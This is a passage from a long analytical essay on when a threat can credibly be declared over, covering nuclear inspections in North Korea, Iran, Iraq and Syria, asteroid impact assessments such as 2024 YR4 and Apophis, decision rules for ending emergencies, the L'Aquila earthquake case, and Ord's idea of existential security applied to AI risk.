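Trump's claim might have been a judgement about North Korea's intentions, like the judgements that ended the Cold War. North Korea had stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, which reduced the immediate danger of war. But Trump's government didn't treat the threat as over. Nine days after the tweet, he renewed the American national emergency over North Korea, citing an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from its weapons-usable nuclear material. The following January, American intelligence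 chiefs told Congress that North Korea was unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons. It has since tested more long-range missiles.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran is a harder case because the evidence supports part of what Trump said. On the night that American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, he announced that Iran's key enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". He could not have had a proper damage assessment by then. Within days, news organisations reported a preliminary, low-confidence assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by only months. The director of the CIA then said new intelligence showed that several facilities would take years to rebuild, while the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

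These estimates concerned buildings and machines, which satellites can partly see, not uranium. The facilities do seem to have suffered severe damage, and according to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that just before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, fairly close to the roughly 90% that a bomb normally needs. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from operating records. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA assumes is enough for a first bomb.

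Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where its enriched uranium is now. Before the 2025 strikes, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. In the months before its June 2026 report, the IAEA had access only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, although the strikes had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged. The agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In February, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Iran could have been moving the uranium, or only repairing or guarding the entrance.

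The position had barely changed by late November. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month but saw no other sites. On 13 November Grossi reported that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Iran had told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The war the United States and Israel had begun in February was still unresolved, and American forces struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November.

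According to Fakti.bg's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran*, Grossi has said that there is no evidence that Iran is building a bomb, but that he can't confirm that its programme is exclusively peaceful. Both statements can be true because inspectors who have lost access have little evidence for either conclusion. The IAEA had already said before the strikes that it couldn't give that assurance because Iran had not answered its questions about undeclared material, so the bombing made an existing problem worse.

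A day before Grossi's November report, Trump suggested that no deal with Iran was needed, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). But he had long said that the war was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which is hard to reconcile with having already obliterated the programme in 2025. The State Department was also offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. WHO had also offered a reward for smallpox cases, to test its belief that there were none. The American offer more likely shows that the government didn't know what was left.

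The IAEA also has critics on the other side. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complains that the June report ignores bombed sites connected with nuclear weapons work and only lists the declared sites that the attacks affected, despite public information about the damage. More detail would be useful, but satellite images can't show what is inside a collapsed tunnel, and the IAEA would lose some of its authority if it certified things its inspectors had not checked.

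### Whose verdicts people believed

The IAEA reached its verdict on South Africa under very favourable conditions. Its inspectors could go almost anywhere, the people who had built the bombs explained their work, and the agency gained nothing by clearing the country. Iraq in 2003 gave inspectors similar access but only some of the explanation. Blix complained that it granted access more readily than it answered questions, and access is not much use to inspectors who don't know which building to search.

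The American government did not accept ElBaradei's finding on Iraq, although it was correct and the IAEA had no evident stake in it. The Iraq Survey Group convinced far more people the following year, partly because it had greater access. It also worked for the government that had gone to war over the weapons and would have benefited most from finding them, so few people could suspect it of searching carelessly. Trump's statements about North Korea and Iran were easier to doubt because each announced the success of his own policy.

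Inspectors answer to governments, which can have a stake in the outcome even when the inspectors do not. In December 2015 the IAEA's board closed its investigation into Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* notes that Iran had not fully answered the IAEA's questions, and that the nuclear deal could not take effect until the board closed the investigation. Three years later the IAEA began a second investigation, into nuclear material that Iran had apparently never declared.

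Syria's new leaders gain foreign goodwill by exposing Assad's weapons, which makes them believable when they report another cache. According to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda, Syria's cooperation had also enabled the IAEA to resolve its old questions about the country's nuclear activities by September 2026. Yet Russia, Assad's former ally, still disputes the OPCW's findings against him, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Certification will be harder when Damascus says that nothing is left to find. Like any government, it will then want the case closed, but inspectors will be able to confirm its claim only if they have searched enough of the remaining sites.

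## Ruling out an asteroid impact by calculation

Declarations that a threat has ended are easiest to believe when they concern asteroids. Astronomers sometimes find an asteroid that might hit the Earth, calculate how likely that is, and cancel the alarm once better measurements show that it will miss. Unlike weapons inspectors, they don't depend on a government that may have something to hide. But each declaration covers only one asteroid, and nobody has declared that asteroids in general are no longer a threat.

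### From positions to a probability

A telescope image shows an asteroid's direction against the background stars at a known time. Astronomers measure many such positions and find the orbit that fits them best under the laws of gravity. Each position has a small error, so a range of orbits fits the data almost as well. *Global Asteroid Risk Analysis* (2014) explains that this range is long and thin, because the asteroid's path is usually much more certain than its place along the path.

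Software then searches the range for orbits that would hit the Earth, usually within the next century. A group of orbits that would hit on the same date by the same route is a "virtual impactor". If $F$ is that group and $q(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability density of orbit $\mathbf{x}$ given the observations, the chance of that impact is

$$P = \int_F q(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}.$$

NASA's monitoring system, Sentry-II, searches for impacts among orbits within seven standard deviations of the best fit. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (2021) puts the chance that the true orbit lies outside that range at less than 8 in a billion. This figure is only as reliable as the estimates of the measurement errors, so astronomers spend much of their effort checking those estimates.

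### Why the probability rises before it falls

Suppose the best estimate is that an asteroid will miss the Earth's centre by a distance $d$, with a standard error of $\sigma$ along the line of greatest uncertainty. If the Earth's width $w$ is small compared with $\sigma$, and we ignore the pull of its gravity, the chance of a hit is roughly

$$P \approx \frac{w}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

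As astronomers reduce $\sigma$, the Earth at first fills a larger share of the possible positions, so the fraction grows. The exponential term shrinks because the Earth ends up ever further out in the tail of the distribution. For a fixed $d$, the probability peaks when $\sigma = d$. Here are the results for an asteroid that will miss by 280,000 km, with $w$ = 12,700 km:

| Standard error | Chance of impact |
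|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% |
| 500,000 km | 0.9% |
| 280,000 km | 1.1% |
| 140,000 km | 0.5% |
| 70,000 km | 0.002% |

In practice the best estimate of $d$ also changes as new observations arrive, so real probabilities fluctuate more than this. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes a rise followed by a fall to zero, or nearly zero, as typical.

This pattern is less reassuring than it sounds, because an asteroid that was going to hit would produce the same early rise in probability. A 3% probability already reflects the fact that most such cases end without an impact, so if the calculations are sound, about three in every hundred alarms at that level should end in one.

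### The Torino scale

Astronomers report the danger to the public on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. A working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999, according to The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale*. The scale combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do, but ignores how far off it is. *Torino Scale*, published by NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, defines level 0 as a chance of impact that is zero or "so low as to be effectively zero". Astronomers can therefore assign level 0 without proving that an impact is impossible. According to the description of level 1, new observations will very likely move the object to level 0, so the public learns from the first warning that the threat will probably be ruled out.

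Astronomers reworded the Torino scale in 2005 because its language had been too alarming. They had described a Level 2 object as "meriting concern", and changed the description to say that there is no cause for public concern. Under the new wording, an object merits public attention only if the chance of a regionally damaging impact within a decade is above 1 in 100, according to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*.

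In Universe Today's *Torino Scale Revised*, Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, says that astronomers debated keeping possible collisions secret until they knew more. The working group decided firmly on openness. This guarantees some public false alarms, but it also lets outsiders see when an alarm is cancelled and check the reasons.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier, at about twice the distance of the Moon. Three centres soon listed a possible impact on 22 December 2032: NASA's in California, the European Space Agency's (ESA) in Italy, and NEODyS, a service that began at the University of Pisa.

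By 21 January the probability was about 0.5% and rising. Davide Farnocchia of NASA's centre reports in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025) that the three centres held technical meetings on the next two days to find out why their results differed. They compared how they weighted observations, rejected outliers and handled timing errors. They agreed that small differences were acceptable but that 1% "should be crossed at the same time". All three crossed it on 27 January, and the asteroid went from level 1 to level 3.

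The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning when the chance of impact reaches 1%, if the object is larger than about 10 metres. IAWN is a worldwide group of observers and modellers that the United Nations recommended, and by February 2025 it had 61 signatories from 28 countries. Its notice of 29 January was its first, according to IAWN (2025). The notice went to the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies plan how they might deflect an asteroid. That group's own criteria are a chance of impact above 1%, a date within 50 years and a size above 50 metres, according to the summary of IAWN's (2025) autumn meeting. Nobody could yet tell whether 2024 YR4 met the size criterion, because estimates ran from 40 to 90 metres.

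Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how the asteroid faded as it moved away, until only large telescopes could follow it. Then a full moon stopped observations for about a week. When they resumed, the probability rose to its peak and collapsed within days:

| Date (2025) | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
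| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

These are NASA's figures, mostly from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). ESA's own peak was 2.8%.

IAWN announced the all-clear on 24 February. Its *Final Notification* (2025) went to the same two bodies as the original warning and named the three centres that had calculated the impact probability. IAWN's rules called for a new notice once that probability fell below 1%, which had happened by 21 February. IAWN waited to confirm the drop, and by the time it issued the notice, the probability was 0.004%.

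The notice's claim of "no significant potential" for an impact in the next century was weaker than a claim of no potential at all. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the centres did not formally exclude the 2032 impact until 8 March. An impact in 2047 remained possible, though very unlikely, until 2026. The declaration was still not premature, because it claimed only that the potential was not significant and it gave the probability of an impact.

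Observation of the asteroid continued after the all-clear. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the asteroid dropped to level 0 and that IAWN concluded its related activities. The EPSC-DPS abstract *2024 YR4* (2025) gives a size of 60 metres, give or take 7, based on James Webb Space Telescope observations in March. It also gives a 92% chance that the asteroid was above 50 metres, so it would probably have met the planning group's size criterion after all.

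### The remaining chance for the Moon

As the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth fell, its chance of hitting the Moon rose from 0.8% in mid-February to about 4% by the summer. A lunar impact would have put astronauts most at risk, though debris might also have damaged satellites. Astronomers did not expect to see the asteroid again until 2028.

De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give enough numbers for a reader to check the lunar figure. Along the line of greatest uncertainty, the old orbit put the asteroid 269,000 km to one side of the Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, it had to be between 257,870 and 260,500 km away. A normal distribution with that mean and error gives the interval a probability of

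$$\Phi(0.48) - \Phi(0.37) \approx 4.2\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of the distribution below a given number of standard errors. NASA's official figure was 4.3%.

Webb found the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was the faintest near-Earth object ever detected. Three groups within the team measured its position by different methods, and their results agreed. The new estimate was 280,610 km with a standard error of 720 km, about 28 standard errors from the nearest orbit that would hit the Moon. Even if the errors were several times larger than the team thought, the calculation would still rule out an impact.

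On 5 March NASA (2026) announced that asteroid 2024 YR4 would pass 21,200 km from the lunar surface. It stressed that the asteroid's orbit had not changed and that astronomers had only located it more precisely. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* confirmed the result. The refined orbit calculation also ruled out an impact with the Earth for the next 100 years. On 28 September 2026, more than six months after both agencies had ruled out a lunar impact, the news site bdnews24 still published a story headlined *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon*.

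### Apophis

Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, caused a more serious alarm in December 2004. The chance that it would hit the Earth in 2029 reached almost 3%, and Apophis rose to level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest any object has reached. The alarm lasted only a few days. Micheli and colleagues recount that astronomers found Apophis in archived images from three months before its discovery, and that the longer record of observations ruled out an impact in 2029.

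Impacts after 2029 still had to be ruled out. Apophis will pass less than 32,000 km from the Earth that year, and the Earth's gravity will bend its orbit, so a small difference in where it passes could decide whether it hits on a later visit. *Note about the impact possibilities of asteroid (99942) Apophis* (2010) put the chance for 2036 at about 4.5 in a million, the same value another team had reached. An earlier calculation from a shorter set of observations had given 0.6 in a million, so the additional data had temporarily raised the estimated risk.

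Later observations ruled out an impact in 2036 but left a slight risk for 2068. On 8–10 March 2021 astronomers bounced radar signals off Apophis, using antennas in California and West Virginia, according to JPL's *Radar Observations of Asteroid 99942 Apophis* (2021). Radar measures distance directly, unlike an ordinary image. In IFLScience's *Earth is officially safe from asteroid Apophis for the next century*, Farnocchia says the uncertainty in Apophis's 2029 position fell from hundreds of kilometres to "just a handful". JPL's *NASA Analysis* (2021) announced that there was no risk of an impact for at least 100 years, and NASA removed Apophis from its risk list. This had taken more than sixteen years, but keeping a risk of a few in a million under review placed almost no burden on the public.

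### One asteroid or all of them

Ruling out an impact by Apophis does not rule out one by an undiscovered asteroid. NASA was tracking more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids by December 2025, according to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*. The important figure for the threat as a whole is survey completeness, the share of existing asteroids that astronomers have found. It plays much the same role as surveillance sensitivity in the search for a disease.

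NASA estimates that surveys have found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, which could cause a global catastrophe, and somewhat less than half of those wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region. About 25,000 asteroids are thought to be wider than 140 metres, so well over 10,000 have yet to be found. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of all near-Earth asteroids above that size by 2020.

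Astronomers can estimate the share of asteroids they have missed from how often surveys detect ones already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids in new images are already catalogued, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. The raw ratio overstates completeness because surveys keep finding the asteroids that are easiest to see, so researchers correct it with simulations.

For asteroids wider than 1 km, such calculations come close to an all-clear for the whole class. If one hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, the chance of an impact in an average century is 1 in 5,000. Finding 95% of them, and calculating that none of those will hit this century, lowers the chance to about 1 in 100,000. Comets from the outer solar system are a separate problem, since they can arrive with little warning. Astronomers cannot make the same claim for objects the size of 2024 YR4, which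 they noticed only after it had passed the Earth.

Better surveys could also make it harder to rule out individual impacts. De Wit and colleagues consider an imaginary asteroid about 10 metres wide on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its calculated chance of impact was still above 1%. Without Webb, the catalogue would have kept that figure even though the asteroid was going to miss. New telescopes will find many more objects this small, and Webb has limited time to follow them.

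### Why people can believe these verdicts

Gravity is well understood, and what people say about an asteroid doesn't affect its path. Observations go to a public clearing house, the Minor Planet Center, so anyone with the skill can repeat the calculation. Old images are often public too, and *2024 YR4* (2026) reports possible sightings from 2016 in one archive. But Farnocchia warned that images in which the asteroid isn't visible are hard to interpret, and that people should use them as evidence only as a last resort.

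The three centres were only partly independent. They had developed their software separately, which protects against programming errors, but they used the same observations and discussed their differences before publishing. Agreement on a number alone would therefore have been weak evidence, but the centres also traced their differences to particular choices about the data. Observers used several telescopes so that a fault in one could not mislead everybody.

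No law or emergency budget depended on the alarm, so nobody had much reason to prolong it. People might have more reason to prolong a worse one. In one case in Farnocchia's simulations from early February, the probability of impact rose above 20%. Space agencies would then have started spending heavily on a deflection mission, and contractors would have had a financial interest in whether the asteroid was still considered a threat.

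Pandemics and arms control lack most of these conditions:

| Condition | Pandemics | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Partly: immunity, variants and behaviour change | Partly: inspectors can measure uranium but not intentions |
| Open data | Partly: countries report unevenly | Mostly absent: the inspected state controls access |
| Several centres | Partly: many teams model the same weak data | Mostly absent: usually one agency has access |
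| No adversary | Usually, though some governments hide cases | Absent |
| No dependent powers | Absent: laws, funding and border rules | Absent: sanctions and sometimes war |

Independent recalculation is the easiest of the five to copy and probably the least useful alone. Many teams could have recalculated how much of Iraq's chemical arsenal was unaccounted for, but they would all have got the same answer from the same incomplete records.

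## Declaring too early or too late: costs, incentives and the limits of a clean record

Astronomers could keep the asteroid Apophis on a risk list for sixteen years because doing so cost almost nothing. Keeping most other emergencies open is expensive, so whoever decides when to end one has to weigh that expense against the chance that the threat persists.

### A rule for when to declare

Some of the clearest work on this problem concerns weeds. Managers who no longer find an invasive plant in their surveys have to decide when to stop looking. *Declaring eradication of invasive species* (2009) describes the two possible errors: stopping while the plant survives, which may let it spread undetected and do great damage, and continuing after it has gone, which wastes money on surveys.

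Let $q$ be the probability that a threat persists, $F$ the cost of a premature declaration, and $D$ the cost of one more period of needless emergency. Declaring now has an expected cost of $qF$. Waiting wastes $D$ if the threat has already gone, which has probability $1-q$. Declaring is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$qF < (1-q)D, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{D}{D+F}.$$

The table applies this rule to a threat that is initially as likely to be present as absent. It uses the same formula for clean searches as the smallpox example.

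| Cost of a premature declaration | Declare when $q$ is below | Clean searches needed, 50% sensitivity | Clean searches needed, 10% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9D$ | 10% | 4 | 21 |
| $99D$ | 1% | 7 | 44 |
| $999D$ | 0.1% | 10 | 66 |
| $1{,}000{,}000D$ | about one in a million | 20 | 132 |

Going from $99D$ to a million times $D$ only about triples the number of searches, because each clean search multiplies the odds against the threat. But this holds only if the searches are independent. With the unsearchable places in the smallpox example, $q$ would never fall below about 9%, so only the first row's bar could be met.

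The rule also assumes that one more period of emergency would avert all of $F$. Suppose it has only a 10% chance of revealing the threat and otherwise postpones the loss. Waiting then averts a tenth of $F$ on average, and the 1% bar rises to about 9%. The threat is just as dangerous, but waiting does little to prevent the loss, and the money would be better spent on searching for the threat.

A full solution accounts for more than one future period. *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) does this for the opposite decision, when to declare that an epidemic has begun. At each step, its method compares the loss from declaring now with the expected loss from waiting and deciding later.

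Estimating the inputs is harder than deriving the formula. According to *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, the first decision model of this kind, from 2006, needed estimates of the species' detectability and persistence, which are often difficult to make. For a pandemic, people also disagree about $D$ and $F$, partly because the two costs fall on different people.

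### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose a threat has the same chance $r$ of striking in every period, whatever happened before. The chance of $n$ quiet periods in a row is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $r$ is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Thirty quiet years therefore exclude only an annual risk above about 10%. Excluding a risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000 years.

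Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 300 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Because this figure is an upper limit, it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked.

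No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By this reasoning, those 81 years rule out only an annual risk above about 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear attack over the next 100 years would be about 98%. The real risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. A clean record is even weaker evidence about a threat that would leave no survivors, because anyone alive to check the record will find it clean. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters.

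The formula assumes that the risk is constant, but some risks grow during a quiet spell. *Regional factors determine the feasibility of an elimination strategy* (2026) models an epidemic in which infected travellers keep arriving. Even when very few people are infectious, the outbreak can't count as over, because it could resurge if enough people are still susceptible. Withdrawing the type 2 polio vaccine similarly created a growing group of susceptible children.

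Officials can declare a threat over much sooner if they understand how it works. This understanding let the smallpox commissions settle for two years of searching, and it let astronomers dismiss the threat from asteroid 2024 YR4 in two months. But such a declaration fails if the understanding is wrong. The 42-day rule for Ebola failed this way when survivors turned out to carry the virus, and Italian officials made a worse mistake of the same kind in 2009.

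### L'Aquila

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months. Gioacchino Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting a large one from radon gas measurements, a method scientists consider unreliable. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called the national Major Risks Commission to the city for 31 March. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L’Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, quotes a wiretap in which Bertolaso told a local official that "we want to reassure the public" and that the meeting would be "more of a media operation". Thomas Jordan, an American seismologist, chaired the international commission that the Italian government set up after the disaster.

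The experts correctly concluded that a series of small shocks was not a sure sign of a strong one. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, told reporters, incorrectly, that scientists saw "no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Jordan says De Bernardinis made the remark before the meeting. *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024) describes him reassuring viewers on live television after it and telling them to go home and have a glass of wine. If he spoke before the meeting, he can't have been reporting what the commission found.

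On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. A few hours earlier, a smaller shock had frightened Vincenzo Vittorini's family. People there customarily spent the night outdoors after a tremor, but he remembered the official assurances and persuaded his wife and nine-year-old daughter to stay inside, where both died when the building collapsed.

Jordan estimates that raising an alarm the week before the earthquake would have been more than 100 times as likely to prove wrong as not raising one. The swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake, perhaps 100-fold, but such probabilities usually remain below 1% a day. Evacuating the city would have been hard to justify at those odds. But a night in the car is only a small inconvenience, so $D$ is tiny and a family could sensibly do so at a much lower probability. By saying there was no danger, De Bernardinis discouraged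 people from sleeping in their cars as well as from evacuating.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, according to Eos. In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila sentenced all seven to six years in prison. Demichelis and Ongaro point out that the trial was about whether the defendants had assessed the risk properly and communicated it well, though many scientists abroad thought the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. In his 943 pages of reasons, the judge blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation, Physics World reports.

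In November 2014 appeal judges cleared the six experts. They cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and suspended it, according to Mackinnon (2014). Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that they acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. Italy's highest court confirmed the experts' acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, the country's geophysics institute. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

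### Who gains from each error

L'Aquila gives officials a reason to fear ending an alarm. The families of people who die after a false reassurance know whom to blame, while the harm from a needless emergency is spread over many people and is hard to trace to one decision. International bodies warned that the risk of litigation could deter scientists from advising governments, according to Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. The final rulings only partly support that forecast, since the courts cleared the scientists but convicted the official who had publicly offered unfounded reassurance. There was also legal pressure against raising an alarm, as Bertolaso had announced before the earthquake that Giuliani would face prosecution for alarming people.

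Leaders can gain from declaring a threat over early. Bertolaso wanted a calm city, Uganda's health ministry wanted investors and tourists, and Trump announced that his own summit had ended the North Korean threat. The public could see each of these motives, but they don't make the claims false.

There is less evidence that agencies prolong emergencies to protect their funding. Ebola funding fell after WHO ended the West African emergency, and in 2019 some people wanted a new PHEIC because it might raise money. So the incentive exists, but neither case shows that an agency acted on it. Stated reasons can't settle the question either. Africa CDC said it kept its mpox emergency in place longer than WHO did because it feared complacency, but an agency protecting its income could give the same explanation.

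The best-known accusation against firms concerns the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ published an investigation of WHO's advisers. Its editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, claimed that the decision to declare a pandemic had "triggered costly pre-established vaccine contracts around the world". It also reported that the person who wrote WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs had been taking money from Roche, which made one of those drugs. Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010) reported that a draft resolution at the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, said the declaration had activated "sleeping contracts" with manufacturers.

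The claim about contracts was at least too broad. The United States, Britain, France and Canada had ordered large amounts of vaccine well before the declaration, and the BMJ investigators acknowledged this, according to CIDRAP's *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions*. The complaint about secrecy was better founded. Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* reports that WHO was withholding the names of its Emergency Committee members and promised to publish them, with any competing interests, once the pandemic was over. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the members' interests while the committee was advising on when to end the emergency.

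Firms don't always gain from a longer emergency. AstraZeneca's no-profit promise gave it a reason to prefer an early end to the pandemic.

### Do people relax after an all-clear?

Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency*, surveyed 5,000 people in Japan in August 2023, three months after the government ended its emergency. They randomly assigned people to five equal groups. Three groups read an alarming news item, such as a hospital's warning that the medical system might collapse, a fourth read a reassuring item, and the fifth read nothing extra. Everyone then estimated their own chance of catching COVID-19 in the next month. The items changed the average estimate by between −0.63 and +0.45 percentage points, with no statistically significant changes. In a similar experiment in April, just before the emergency ended,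 a pessimistic item had a large effect.

The declaration may have made people stop listening. But the April item was more alarming, and immunity, fatigue and media coverage could also have changed, as Chiba and colleagues acknowledge. Before reading anything, respondents put their chance of infection at 9.65% on average, when it was about 2.7%, so they weren't complacent about the level of risk.

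Two studies of behaviour have a different weakness. In both cases a legal requirement also ended, so neither result isolates the effect of the message. After six American states lifted their mask mandates, mask-wearing held steady for almost 30 days and was about three percentage points lower by day 40, according to *Association between COVID-19 outcomes and mask mandates, adherence, and attitudes*. In Ontario, precautions in schools fell abruptly when mandates ended in March 2022, and several participants in *Trends in the Use of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions in Schools* described attitudes suggesting that people thought the pandemic was over.

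Medical screening is a closer parallel, because a patient with a normal result gets a personal all-clear. In *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, people who later learned that they had bowel cancer recalled trusting the earlier result as "an all clear". Members of the public in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* thought such a result might delay a visit to the doctor, but not if symptoms persisted. For lung scans, *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* reports studies in which up to half of patients felt less motivated to stop smoking after screening, though most of the evidence from large randomised trials suggests the opposite. Screening clearly gives some people false reassurance, but it's much less clear that this changes what most of them do.

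An all-clear can also fail to reassure. *A Boomerang Effect of an All-Clear Message on Radiation Risk* (2014) describes an experiment on radiation from mobile phone masts in which people who were already very worried said that a short all-clear message had made them more worried.

Needless alarms may reduce vigilance too, which would add to $D$. Drivers in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* who had received at least one false warning moved over more slowly for a real one. A second false warning made no further difference. Other driving experiments have found similar compliance whatever the rate of false alarms, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*

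### Graded alerts, expiry dates and separate powers

The United States introduced a five-colour terrorism alert, running from green to red, in March 2002. The government changed the level 17 times by 2006 but never lowered it to either of the bottom two, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that he had faced pressure to raise it just before the 2004 election. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that in 2009 an official task force found public indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst.

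Grades work better for asteroids, because outsiders can check the calculation behind a Torino level and tell when it should fall. With the colour code, nobody outside the government could say what would lower the alert from yellow to blue, and an official who lowered it risked being blamed for the next attack.

The system that replaced the colour code in 2011 put an expiry date on every alert, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. With an expiry date, an alarm ends unless somebody acts to extend it. This sometimes works, as when an expiry date ended the Title 42 expulsions after the CDC's own attempt had failed. But renewal can become routine, as it did for the American COVID-19 emergency and WHO's polio recommendations. The 2009 task force proposed a stricter version, in which a raised alert would come down within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified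 keeping it up.

Jordan's commission wanted scientists to estimate the danger and officials to decide what to do about it. It recommended publishing earthquake probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as crises, and agreeing in advance on the probability that would trigger each level of alert. Demichelis and Ongaro warn that even a thousandfold increase can leave the probability of a large earthquake very low, and that people may treat such a risk as zero.

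Separating the finding from the powers also reduces the incentive to distort it, since less money or authority depends on the answer. Congress separated the two for Medicaid's coverage guarantee. But powers can then outlive the emergency that justified them, as the protection from COVID-19 lawsuits has. Separation also does not oblige anyone to act on the finding, as the inspectors in Iraq discovered.

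## What a declaration of AI security would have to establish

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed probably the most demanding end criterion. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity should first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", as *What is existential security* quotes him. An existential risk threatens human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord put the total risk for this century at about one in six, and the largest part, about one in ten, came from artificial intelligence (AI) that does not do what people intend. A declaration of AI security would claim that the risk from such AI had become low and would stay low.

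In Ord's plan, humanity first reaches existential security and then begins the long reflection, a period for working out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. William MacAskill, another philosopher, had described the long reflection before Ord's book appeared. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes him as saying that by the time of this period extinction risks would "have been reduced to basically zero". Proposed lengths range from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years, according to *Long reflection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

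### Low for good

If $r_t$ is the risk of an existential catastrophe in year $t$, the chance of getting through $T$ years is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t).$$

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Any constant risk, however small, makes a catastrophe practically certain eventually, so the annual risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total risk over all time is about 18%. To keep the total below 1% with the same rate of decline, the annual risk would have to start at about 0.005%.

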